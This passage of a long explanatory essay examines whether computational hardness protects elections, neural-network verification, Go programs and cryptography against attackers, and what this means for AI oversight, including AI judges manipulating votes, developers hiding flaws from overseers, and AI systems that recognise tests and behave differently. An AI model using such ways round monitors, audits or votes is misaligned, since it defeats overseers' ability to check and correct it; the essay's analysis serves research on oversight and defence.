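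Borda was highly manipulable even when the network knew only which candidates beat which others head to head. Instant runoff was much harder for the network to manipulate, although the ideal manipulator could still gain quite a lot by manipulating it. Two methods based on head-to-head contests, Minimax and Split Cycle, were the least manipulable overall. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle discards the narrowest defeats wherever majorities form a cycle.

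With six candidates there are 6! = 720 possible ballots. As Holliday and colleagues point out, a voter who knew all the other ballots could test every one. NP-hardness therefore can't explain why any of these methods resisted manipulation. The networks struggled because many different sets of ballots fit the same poll, and a lie that works for some of those sets fails for others.

The results also don't follow the worst-case theory. The table compares how well the networks did with how hard it is to find a manipulation, given full information, as the number of candidates grows.

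| Method | Full information, one manipulator | Networks with partial information |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Easy | Large gains |
| Minimax | Easy | Among the smallest gains |
| Instant runoff | NP-hard | Small gains |
| Nanson | NP-hard | Gains in two of three models of voters |

The 1989 greedy method can manipulate Minimax when the voter sees every ballot, yet Minimax was among the hardest rules for the networks to manipulate. Nanson's rule is NP-hard to manipulate, but networks learned to exploit it when voters' preferences were uniformly random and when those preferences were random variations on a shared ranking. When voters and candidates had positions on a two-dimensional map and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks could not profit from manipulating Nanson, Minimax or Split Cycle.

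How much the networks gained depended heavily on what kind of information they had. When preferences were uniformly random or variations on a shared ranking, sufficiently large networks could profit against all eight voting methods knowing only which candidate won each head-to-head comparison. Knowing the size of each majority added little, except against Borda and a method that falls back on Borda. With six candidates, knowing how many voters ranked each candidate first was nearly useless except against plurality. Networks that knew only who would win if everyone voted honestly could capture 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's gain against instant runoff, but almost none against Minimax or Split Cycle.

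Stronger attackers than these networks are probably possible. The networks were plain ones with up to three hidden layers, and the training method can't handle more than six candidates. An attacker could also skip the network, simulate many electorates that fit the poll, and test all 720 ballots against each. Holliday and colleagues note that this is simple when the poll only ranks the candidates by first-place votes, but may take enormous numbers of simulations when it gives exact margins.

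An overseer can still make manipulation harder by withholding information. Suppose five AI judges rank six candidate answers and an attacker controls one of the judges. The attacker gains a lot if it can see the other four rankings before submitting its own, so the overseer should keep them secret until all the judges have voted. This protection weakens if the attacker can predict the other rankings, for example by privately querying a public model that the other judges run on. The scheme also needs a voting method that does well when votes are hidden, such as Minimax, which a table of NP-hardness results would not have identified.

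### What the defenders reply

The most persuasive reply challenges the assumption that votes are random. Friedgut and colleagues accept that real votes may be far from uniformly distributed, and that no theorem like theirs could hold for every distribution, because some distributions contain only elections that nobody can manipulate. They add that all the easy manipulations might be available to only a small group of voters. Faliszewski and Procaccia also considered the question open in 2010. Procaccia and Rosenschein had tried to address the problem by defining especially hard "junta" distributions. An algorithm that could manipulate elections drawn from these should also succeed on other plausible distributions, but other researchers doubted that the definition was useful.

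Yet structure in real votes can also make manipulation easier. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line, such as from left to right, so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite position. Walsh describes results showing that weighted manipulation of the veto rule, which is NP-hard in general, takes only polynomial time when preferences are single-peaked. Manipulating STV stays NP-hard even then. When every voter vetoes three candidates, weighted manipulation is easy with up to four candidates, NP-hard with five and easy again with six or more. So departures from random voting don't reliably make manipulation harder. Walsh's experiments with correlated and real votes also found few hard cases.

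Defenders have also designed voting rules that are harder to manipulate, though their proofs cover only the worst case. Conitzer and Sandholm added a preliminary round in which candidates meet in pairs and only the winners go on to the main election. This makes even plurality NP-hard to manipulate. If the organisers draw the pairs while voting is under way, manipulation becomes PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe goes well beyond NP.

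A better argument that NP-hardness protects elections is that future elections may have many more candidates. In a search engine that combines the rankings of other engines, every web page is a candidate, and there are too many possible ballots to list. Walsh's running times suggest that STV with hundreds of candidates could be hard to manipulate. But the voters in such systems are programs, and Faliszewski and Procaccia observe that programs have the time and computing power to analyse an election thoroughly. They would also run on far better hardware than a Pentium 4, and they may need only a better result, not the best one.

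### Language models as voters

Language models can now cast votes, for example when several of them choose between proposed answers. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a model can find a false ballot that elects a candidate it prefers. The benchmark has 600 elections with five voters and three to five candidates, under five voting rules. Half of the elections can be manipulated. The model sees its own preferences, all the other ballots and the tie-breaking rule, and a program checks its ballot against every alternative. Depending on the prompt, the model is asked to vote honestly, to get the best winner it can, to remember the value of honest voting, or to act as an expert on voting theory.

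The paper plans to collect 9,600 responses from four model configurations, but it reports only baselines for simple strategies and no results for language models. In the elections that can be manipulated, a randomly chosen ballot improves the result 22 per cent of the time. The figure is 30 per cent for instant runoff and only 13 per cent for Borda, whereas Holliday's networks manipulated Borda more easily than instant runoff. The two experiments differ in several ways, and the benchmark deliberately includes many manipulable elections, but the contrast fits the view that the networks had trouble with instant runoff because they couldn't see the ballots, since a voter who can see them has many profitable lies to choose from.

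The largest elections in the benchmark have only 120 possible ballots, so a model that can run code could solve any of them exactly with a short script. The benchmark's scores will therefore measure how well models reason about elections in text and whether they choose to lie, not how well a voting rule would resist their manipulation.

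## If a system is hard to check, is it hard to attack?

The hardness results for elections concern the attacker's task, but for many AI systems, researchers have proved hardness for the overseer's task of showing that the system never fails. This doesn't mean that attacks are hard, because an attacker needs only one input on which the system fails, while the overseer has to show that no such input exists. Spelda and Stritecky drew a similar link between the two tasks when they expected the difficulty of predicting a model's mistakes to hurt attackers.

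### One failure against none

Suppose a program takes 100-bit inputs and fails on 1 per cent of them. An attacker who tries random inputs needs about 100 attempts on average to find a failure, and can confirm it by running the program. If a second program never fails, a checker who tests its inputs one by one would have to try all $2^{100}$ to be sure that it never fails.

The question "does this system fail on some input?" is in NP if failures are quick to recognise, because a failing input is short evidence for "yes". The opposite question, "is this system safe on every input?", is then in coNP, the class of problems where "no" answers have short evidence. The hardest problems in coNP are called coNP-complete.

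A fast algorithm that always answered one of these questions would also answer the other, by swapping "yes" and "no". So a proof that checking is coNP-complete also proves that detecting failures is NP-hard. But the attacker has an advantage, because it can give up on a system that is hard to break and try another, while a checker has to settle the one it has been given. And if NP differs from coNP, as most theorists believe, some safe systems have no short proof of safety.

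### Checking a neural network

Many neural networks consist largely of ReLU neurons, which add up weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network has an input, within given limits, that violates a given property. Deciding whether the property holds for all inputs within those limits is therefore coNP-complete.

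A 3-SAT formula can be turned into a network of this kind. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" is false only if c is 1 and the other two are 0, so a neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron per clause, the outputs add up to zero exactly when every clause is true. The inputs might also take values between 0 and 1, so for each variable x the network computes

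$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac12\right),$$

which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Some input makes all these quantities zero exactly when the formula has a solution.

Programs called verifiers try to prove properties of a network by calculating limits on its output over a whole region of inputs. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the property is that the output stays below 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x ≥ 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x < 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so the property is proved. But with k neurons to split there can be $2^k$ cases, so verifiers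 depend on calculating limits tight enough to leave few neurons to split.

Verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 properties in the main track, or about 95 per cent, proving 1,493 and finding violations of the other 1,082. The table shows its results on six of the benchmarks, the last two from a second track.

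| Networks | Parameters | Properties | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

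Verifiers have improved a lot. The collision-avoidance properties originally took between seconds and days to check, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes each. Three tools also settled all the 3-SAT networks, though the formulas they encode have at most 100 variables, which is small for a modern solver.

The 95 per cent figure is a rough guide at best. The tiny sentence classifiers account for 40 per cent of the properties, and without them the share falls to 92 per cent. But the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks excluded properties that a simple method could prove. Size is again a poor predictor of difficulty, since the winner did much better on VGG-16 than on the transformers, even though VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters.

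These properties are also narrow. A typical one is that no tiny change to a particular photograph alters the network's answer. An overseer would rather know that a language model never gives dangerous help, but nobody can yet state this as limits on a network's inputs and outputs. The competition's networks are also small compared with large language models. The largest in the 2026 edition is still VGG-16 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), and DeepSeek R1 has almost 5,000 times as many parameters.

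### The same search as attack and as check

Finding a failure is usually much easier than checking that there are none. In a network without special defences, a simple local search tends to find one quickly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports that its authors knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Defences had helped only partly. One of the best-defended models at the time classified 74 per cent of ordinary images correctly, but only 43 per cent after an attacker changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range.

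SobolBox, a tool that took part in VNN-COMP 2025, shows that the same search can perform very differently as an attacker and as a checker. It samples points from the region, improves the most promising ones by local search, and declares the property true if its estimate of the output range contains no violation. Of the 1,080 properties of the sentence classifiers, 433 are true and 647 are false. SobolBox found violations of 215, each of which counts as a successful attack. It declared 795 true, so as a checker it was wrong at least 362 times. A real attacker would have a harder task, because the points are lists of numbers used to represent sentences, and a point that violates a property may not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

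Errors in the tools also hurt the checker more than the attacker. One benchmark in a 2025 competition consisted of 50 false properties, with violations that its designers had hidden from standard searches. The competition's winner found all 50 violations. Two other tools reported 12 and 18 of the properties as proved, which Kaulen and colleagues say probably indicates bugs. If an attacker's tool reports a false failure, the attacker can discover the error by running the network. The checker has no such simple test for a false proof of safety, although the competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

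### Beating a Go program without playing well

In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that perfect play in Go under Japanese rules is EXPTIME-complete when the board can be any size. EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. The hardest of these, the EXPTIME-complete problems, provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. If a game's difficulty protected strong players, a superhuman Go program would be very hard to beat.

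Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a program much stronger than any human player. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of games. Its training took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, and attacks remained possible even when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions before each move. The opponent plays badly by normal standards, and human amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. Human experts have learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the attack also works against other superhuman programs that the opponent never trained against.

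Robson's theorem is about finding the right move in every position against the best possible opponent, but the attacker only had to beat KataGo. An attacker who can run the opponent's program can work out its reply to any move, which turns the game into a puzzle for one player. If the program is fast and makes no random choices, deciding whether some sequence of, say, 300 moves beats it is in NP rather than EXPTIME-complete. The attacker didn't need a general method for solving such puzzles either, since one weakness was enough to win repeatedly.

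The hardness of Go may even help the attacker. No efficient program can play perfectly on boards of every size, so every efficient program misjudges some positions. This gives a defender no reason for confidence, though it doesn't prove that such mistakes occur on the standard board or that anyone can find them.

Defending KataGo has proved difficult. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted after KataGo had trained against their attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Adam Gleave and others tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the problem positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still won roughly 80 to 90 per cent of games against each defended program, mostly with variations on the same trick. Go should be an unusually favourable case for the defender,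 because the rules are exact and these programs learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them.

### Should overseers plan for the worst case?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, uses worst-case hardness to argue that overseers will fail, the opposite of how the arguments so far have used it. Programmers often tolerate an algorithm with a bad worst case because bad cases are rare. Yao argues that overseers of highly capable AI can't rely on that rarity, because a powerful optimiser with the wrong goals searches for the cases they missed. Yao concludes that overseers should plan for the worst case, and offers theorems meant to show that they can't guarantee safety there.

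The KataGo result supports the first half of this argument. KataGo's high average strength did not predict how it would do against an opponent that searched for its mistakes. But the claim that capable AI systems will search in this way is a prediction that none of Yao's theorems establishes. The theorems assume from the start that safety must hold in the worst case.

The theorem about computation is correct for perfect safety. For any logical formula, we can build a system that reads a setting of the variables and acts safely if the setting makes the formula true and unsafely otherwise. The system is perfectly safe exactly when every setting makes the formula true, and recognising such formulas is coNP-complete.

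Yao extends this result to systems that may fail on a small share ε of inputs, but the proof works only if ε is below $2^{-m}$, where m is the number of input bits. A formula that isn't always true may be false for just one setting in $2^m$, and a checker that tolerated a larger share of failures could miss it. Yao suggests that powerful systems need a failure rate of at most one in a billion. That rate is below $2^{-m}$ only if m is 29 or less, and a computer can test all 537 million inputs of 29 bits. Yao also suggests that this tolerance lies within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system, but complexity has the opposite effect, because the theorem doesn't cover this tolerance for longer inputs.

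Some of the other theorems have more serious problems. One is supposed to show that safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so that training could practically never find one. But the proof defines a safety margin that changes continuously with the weights, so a network with more than the required margin stays safe when its weights change slightly. Safe networks would therefore fill a region of positive volume. Yao also reports that 0.372 per cent of 50,000 randomly drawn policies, or about 186, had an acceptable hazard probability of below 1 per cent.

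Another theorem states that for any finite list of audit tests, some system passes them all but fails on an input that isn't on the list. The proof relies on choosing the system after the tests are fixed, so an overseer can avoid the problem by drawing the tests at random once the system is finished.

### What a small error rate buys

If a system fails on at least a share ε of inputs, the probability that it passes N independent random tests is at most

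$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le e^{-\varepsilon N}.$$

A system that fails on a fraction ε of inputs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of N = 3/ε random tests. So about 300 tests without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and 3 million are good evidence that it is below one in a million. Neither number depends on the size of the system or the number of possible inputs, though a checker who insists on perfect safety may face $2^{100}$ inputs. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the checker needs 3 billion tests, which take about 35 days at 1,000 per second if a program can judge the outputs that fast.

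Yao makes a similar calculation and concludes that evidence about very rare disasters is practically impossible to get. This argument is strong when the evidence has to come from real accidents or people have to judge each test, but weaker when software can generate and judge the tests. Yao also describes a system with a hidden trap controlled by a secret key, and argues that checking the system requires breaking the cryptography. But the trap goes off on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss it only about once in a million attempts.

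A low failure rate applies only to the distribution of inputs the checker sampled, and an attacker draws from a different one. NNV, a tool in the 2025 competition, can use a statistical method that copes better with large networks but offers only probabilistic guarantees. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, NNV declared 190 of the 200 properties true, far more than any other tool proved. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding errors in the counterexamples, 19 of those verdicts turned out to be wrong. An AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards.

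Yao is therefore right that random testing isn't enough against an attacker who searches. But that doesn't mean an overseer must rule out every failure. If a system fails on a single 100-bit input and nothing about its behaviour hints at which one, the attacker can't find it either, unless they put it there. The failures that matter most are those an attacker could find, and the best evidence about them comes from people or programs that search as hard as an attacker would.

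### Building systems that are easier to check

coNP-completeness means that some networks are hard to check, but a developer can choose one that isn't. In "certified training", the developer trains a network so that a verifier can prove things about it. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers and the results of checking each on 10,000 images. The table shows three of them, all trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An image counts as certified if the network classifies it correctly and the verifier proves that no change of the stated size to its pixels alters the answer.

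| Network | Allowed change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

Across all six networks, the verifier ran out of time on only about 5 per cent of images. But these networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones, which classify more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The wider network was about two percentage points more accurate than the narrower one, but the verifier left more than twice as many of its images undecided. A developer under commercial pressure may not accept the loss of accuracy, and the guarantee still covers only tiny changes to pixels.

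A developer with something to hide could also deliberately make its network harder to verify. A tool called ReluSplitter, made to produce harder tests for verifiers, does this by rewriting a network without changing the function it computes. On a 2025 benchmark built with ReluSplitter, the winning verifier settled 78 per cent of the properties. An overseer can respond by refusing to approve any network that it can't verify, so that the developer has to make the network checkable.

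AI can also help the checker. Anthropic's Claude Code, directed by two researchers, spent two months writing most of Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition.

Often the easiest option is to avoid the coNP-complete problem. Yao's proof that checking is in coNP relies on a quick way to recognise an unsafe output. An overseer with such a test can check each output before releasing it and block every unsafe one, even if the system can still produce them. In Yao's construction, this means evaluating the formula in a single pass for the one setting that has arrived, instead of proving something about all $2^m$ settings.

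This works only if blocking an output is safe. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a collision-avoidance system has to give the pilot some instruction. It also requires a test that detects harm in a single output, and there may be no such test available for a long computer program or a piece of strategic advice.

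## Would problems that are hard on average protect better?

Soon after public-key encryption was invented, cryptographers tried to base its security on an NP-hard problem. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced the idea in 1976. According to *NP-hard problems aren't always hard*, they thought the new theory of NP-completeness might supply suitable problems if someone could extend it beyond the worst case. In 1978, before anyone had done so, Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a cipher that used a close relative of PARTITION, but Adi Shamir broke the cipher four years later.

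### The knapsack cipher

The subset-sum problem, or knapsack problem, is to find numbers in a list that add up to a given target. PARTITION is the special case in which the target is half the list's total, so a fast algorithm for subset sum would also solve PARTITION. Since PARTITION is NP-hard, subset sum is too.

Some lists are easy, though. In the list 2, 3, 7, 15, 31, each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones. To reach 24, you can't use 31, and you must use 15, because the smaller numbers add up to only 12. You then need 9 more, so you must use 7, and the 2 completes the sum. Merkle and Hellman's cipher disguises a list of this kind.

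1. The receiver picks the easy list above and two more secret numbers, a multiplier of 17 and a modulus of 61.
2. The receiver multiplies each number by 17, keeps the remainder after division by 61, and publishes the results: 34, 51, 58, 11, 39.
3. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, a sender adds the first, third and fourth published numbers and transmits the sum, 103.
4. The receiver undoes the disguise by multiplying by 18, because 17 × 18 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 61. The product 103 × 18 leaves 24, which is 2 + 7 + 15, so the bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0.

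An eavesdropper sees only the 103 and a list of numbers with no obvious order. Merkle and Hellman suggested using 100 numbers of about 200 bits each, which are far too large for the table method that solves PARTITION when the numbers are small.

Shamir's attack works without the receiver's exact secrets. Multiplying each published number by 18/61, or about 0.29508, and keeping only the part after the decimal point gives the easy list with each number divided by 61. Any fraction close enough to 18/61 also works. With 0.295, the published numbers become 0.03, 0.045, 0.11, 0.245 and 0.505, and each is again larger than the sum of the earlier ones. The transmitted 103 becomes 0.385, which is 0.03 + 0.11 + 0.245, so the eavesdropper recovers the same five bits.

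Shamir found such a fraction by looking for one that leaves a tiny remainder for several published numbers at once. This search amounts to solving an integer program with only a few unknowns, which Hendrik Lenstra had recently shown how to do in polynomial time. Ernest Brickell later broke a stronger version of the scheme that repeated the disguise several times.

Both attacks used traces of the easy list from which every key was made, which remained after the multiplication, so they didn't need to solve subset sum in general. Similarly, a generator that plants a solution in a 3-SAT formula can leave a pattern in how often each variable appears. The NP-hardness of subset sum therefore didn't protect the cipher's users.

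### One-way functions and five possible worlds

The cipher needed a one-way function. A function f is one-way if a fast algorithm computes f(x) from x, but every fast algorithm A, even one that flips coins, almost always fails to go back:

$$\Pr_{x}\big[\,f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\,\big] < \frac{1}{n^{c}}$$

for every constant c, once n is large enough. Here x is a random string of n bits. The attacker doesn't have to recover x itself, since any input with the same output counts as a success. Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate, since factoring the product seems to be hard. Most of the functions in use come from number theory, and the complexity theorist Christos Papadimitriou remarked in 1995 that "NP-completeness is largely irrelevant to public-key cryptography".

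One-way functions require more than average-case hardness. They also require a way to generate hard instances together with their solutions, which is done by choosing x and computing the instance f(x). A distribution can be hard on average without anyone knowing how to do this. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, distinguished by which kinds of hardness exist.

| World | What is true there | What a defender can use |
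|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly so | No hard problems in NP |
| Heuristica | NP has hard instances, but they are rare under every distribution that a fast program can sample | Hard instances that take about as long to find as to solve |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but no one-way functions exist | Hard instances whose solutions the defender doesn't know either |
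| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Digital signatures and encryption with a shared secret key |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | All of these and public-key encryption |

Nobody knows which of these worlds we live in. Internet security depends on our living in Cryptomania, but proving that P differs from NP would rule out little more than Algorithmica.

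### From the worst case to the average case

Theorists would like to rule out Heuristica with a reduction that turns any 3-SAT formula into random instances of some problem in NP. An algorithm that solved most random instances could then solve every formula. In 2006 Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed that the most natural kind of reduction almost certainly can't do this. Such a reduction chooses all its questions before seeing any answers and works with any algorithm that answers them, however slow.

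In the simplest case, the reduction's questions are random instances, of which, say, 40 per cent have the answer "yes". To prove that a formula has no solution, a prover can run the reduction many times and supply a solution for every "yes" question. A checker who knows the 40 per cent figure would notice if many solutions were missing, so the prover can't pass off more than a few "yes" questions as "no". Every formula without a solution would then have short evidence that it has none, given a little advice of the kind that trained weights provide, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

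*Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions* (Hirahara, 2021) gets around the barrier with a proof that uses the speed of the assumed algorithm. The theorem concerns UP, the class of NP problems in which each instance has at most one solution that a given checker accepts. If some problem in UP can't be solved in $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps, then some NP problem is hard on average under a distribution that a fast program can sample. For NP as a whole, the corresponding assumption gives a weaker result, that some NP problem can't be solved by any average-case algorithm whose running time on each instance is quick to estimate in advance.

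The unusual time bound comes from applying the assumed average-case algorithm to itself. If the algorithm takes $n^2$ steps, nesting it k layers deep takes $n^{2^k}$ steps. The proof requires a small multiple of log n layers, so the total is close to exponential but below $2^{n/\log n}$.

The theorem therefore assumes far more than P ≠ NP. 3-SAT can't be the hard problem. Writing down m clauses takes about m log m bits, so exhaustive search fits within the time bound. For the same reason, Anthropic's fast 3-SAT algorithm doesn't directly refute the assumption. A better candidate is the problem of deciding whether a small circuit of a given type can produce a given table of outputs. For several types this is NP-complete, and in 2021 nobody knew an algorithm much faster than exhaustive search. But even if the assumption is true, the theorem doesn't provide a one-way function, and nothing connects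 its hard distribution to the instances an overseer meets.

Lattice problems have a much more useful reduction. A lattice consists of all the points you can reach by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors. Finding its shortest non-zero vector seems to be very hard in hundreds of dimensions. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that a fast algorithm for certain random lattice problems would yield a fast algorithm to approximate the length of the shortest non-zero vector in every lattice. So if approximating this length is hard for any lattices, the random problems are hard too.

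In 2005 Oded Regev proved a similar result for learning with errors, using a reduction that runs on a quantum computer. Many encryption schemes are now based on this problem. As *TAPAS* (2025) describes it, an attacker receives samples, each with a random list of numbers **a** and a noisy combination of those numbers with a secret list **s**. Suppose **s** is (3, 5) and all sums are reduced to their remainders after division by 17. For **a** = (4, 7), the sum is 4 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 47, which leaves a remainder of 13, and an error of 1 changes this to 14. Gaussian elimination would find the secret if there were no errors, just as it solves random XORSAT, but here each step combines several errors, and the result soon looks random.

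Regev's and Ajtai's results don't base cryptography on NP-hardness, because cryptographic reductions need approximation factors of about n or more. With a factor of n, an algorithm for 500 dimensions may be wrong about the shortest length by a factor of 500. Theorists have proved NP-hardness only for much smaller factors. Dorit Aharonov and Regev proved that for factors from about √n upwards, the yes-or-no version of the problem is in both NP and coNP, so it can't be NP-hard unless NP equals coNP.

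### Who draws the instance?

Cryptography protects a defender who draws a hard problem instance at random, keeps the matching secret private and leaves the attacker no way to succeed without solving that instance. Some parts of oversight meet these conditions.

An overseer can sign every program it approves with a secret key, and servers can refuse to run anything without a valid signature. An AI system then has to forge a signature, steal the key or get around the servers' check to run an unapproved program. The overseer can also use a secret key to choose which outputs to inspect. An attacker who can't predict the choice can't steer bad outputs away from inspection.

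Neither mechanism helps the overseer judge the instance it inspects, since that instance still comes from the task or the attacker. Adding a hard random formula wouldn't help, because an attacker can get a flawed program past a reviewer without solving the formula. A model's developer can also generate the random instance, keep the secret, and use the same hardness to hide flaws from the overseer.

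### Signed answers

Cryptography can still protect a judgement after someone has made it. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) consider an employer who wants to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights. An AI system has assessed the employee's medical records, and checking the assessment requires a physician's judgement. The employer should learn that the conclusion is correct but nothing else about the records. A proof that achieves this is called zero-knowledge.

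They model the physician as an oracle, a function f that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. The AI system claims that it knows some confidential data w for which a public checking procedure D, with access to f, accepts the conclusion x:

$$\text{there is a } w \text{ such that } D^{f}(x,w)=1.$$

Their first theorem shows that zero-knowledge proofs of such claims are impossible in general, even if the employer's check may take longer than D itself. The proof uses a random oracle, whose answers are independent coin flips. These answers can be pictured as a table of random zeros and ones with $2^m$ rows and m columns, where the AI system claims to know a row that is all zeros. A cheating system could pick any row, pretend that its entries are zeros and otherwise follow the protocol. The verifier can notice this only by looking up an entry in that row. But the same verifier must then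 also look up an entry in an honest system's row, which reveals the secret. Chiesa and colleagues also extend the impossibility result to debate.

Their second theorem avoids the problem by having the oracle sign its answers. In the medical example, the protocol works roughly as follows.

1. The AI system sends the physician every question that D requires.
2. The physician returns each answer with a digital signature covering both the question and the answer.
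3. The system runs D with these answers.
4. It sends the employer a zero-knowledge proof that it knows records and correctly signed answers with which D accepts.

Anyone with the physician's public key can check a signature without asking the physician again. The proof in step 4 therefore concerns an ordinary computation, which cryptographers already know how to prove in zero knowledge. The theorem covers every oracle and every computation of this form. Checking the proof is much faster than running D, and the AI system's work is also efficient.

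The theorem's only hardness assumption is that collision-resistant hash functions exist. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and it is collision-resistant if no efficient attacker can find two inputs that produce the same string. Debate needs an honest opponent, and earlier protocols with a single prover need D to give the right result even when a few oracle answers are wrong. This protocol needs neither, but it does need a signer who signs only genuine answers and keeps the key private. The signer also sees every question, so the records are hidden from the employer but not from the physician.

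A signature proves who gave an answer but doesn't prove that the answer was right. The AI system supplies w, so it can look for false or selective records that mislead the physician, unless x specifies the real records precisely enough to prevent this. The theorem also assumes that the physician always gives the same answer to the same question. Real physicians are less consistent, so a system could ask a question ten times and use only the most convenient answer. A signer who keeps a record of past questions could prevent that. But no cryptographic assumption makes it hard to mislead the physician, and an attacker can use a learned heuristic to do so.

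### Trust from failed attacks

Nobody has proved that any function is one-way. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, so finding one is at least as hard as proving that P differs from NP. The evidence for average-case hardness is that many capable people have tried to break particular schemes and failed.

This evidence can change quickly. On 10 April 2024, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a version of learning with errors. The algorithm would also have given good approximations for every lattice, through Regev's reduction. *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) records that eight days later Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug that Chen could not fix. The attack failed because of that bug, and Ajtai's and Regev's reductions had offered no protection against it. They show only that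 breaking the random problem would also break the worst-case one, and Chen's algorithm would have broken both.

A problem an overseer invents for its own use has no history of failed attacks. Even if it resembles a well-studied problem, the overseer may have added structure that makes it easier to solve, as Merkle and Hellman did.

### What AI has changed

In a 2022 project called SALSA, researchers trained a neural network to attack learning with errors. The network learns to predict the noisy value from **a**. If it succeeds even partly, the attackers change one entry of **a** at a time and see how much the prediction changes. The prediction should stay about the same when the matching entry of the secret is 0, so the attackers can tell which entries of the secret are nonzero.

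The first version recovered secrets with up to 128 entries, at most four of them 1 and the rest 0. There are only about 10.7 million such secrets with exactly four ones, so a computer could have tried them all. A later version, PICANTE, recovered secrets with 350 entries and 60 ones, which allow far too many possibilities to try. But these secrets were still unusually sparse. ML-KEM, the encryption standard for which learning with errors matters most, uses secrets with at least 512 entries, most of them nonzero. *TAPAS* provides datasets for developing learned attacks further.

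Language models have had more success by doing mathematics and writing programs. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a signature scheme that the US standards institute, NIST, was evaluating. The model worked for about 60 hours, largely on its own, on a scheme that experts had examined for two years. For the smallest test version, the work needed to recover a key fell from about $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ operations, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme.

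The published results on RSA are more modest. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors and factored an 896-bit number. The run took ten days and about 30 years of processor time. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found more efficient ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

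Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that a single forgery takes four billion requests. At 1,000 requests per second, that would take about 46 days, giving a signer who counts requests plenty of time to notice. Antipov also reports a 3.5-fold cut in the computation required. That removes less than two bits of security, while NIST estimates that 2048-bit keys provide 32 more bits than 1024-bit keys, so defenders can restore the margin by using longer keys.

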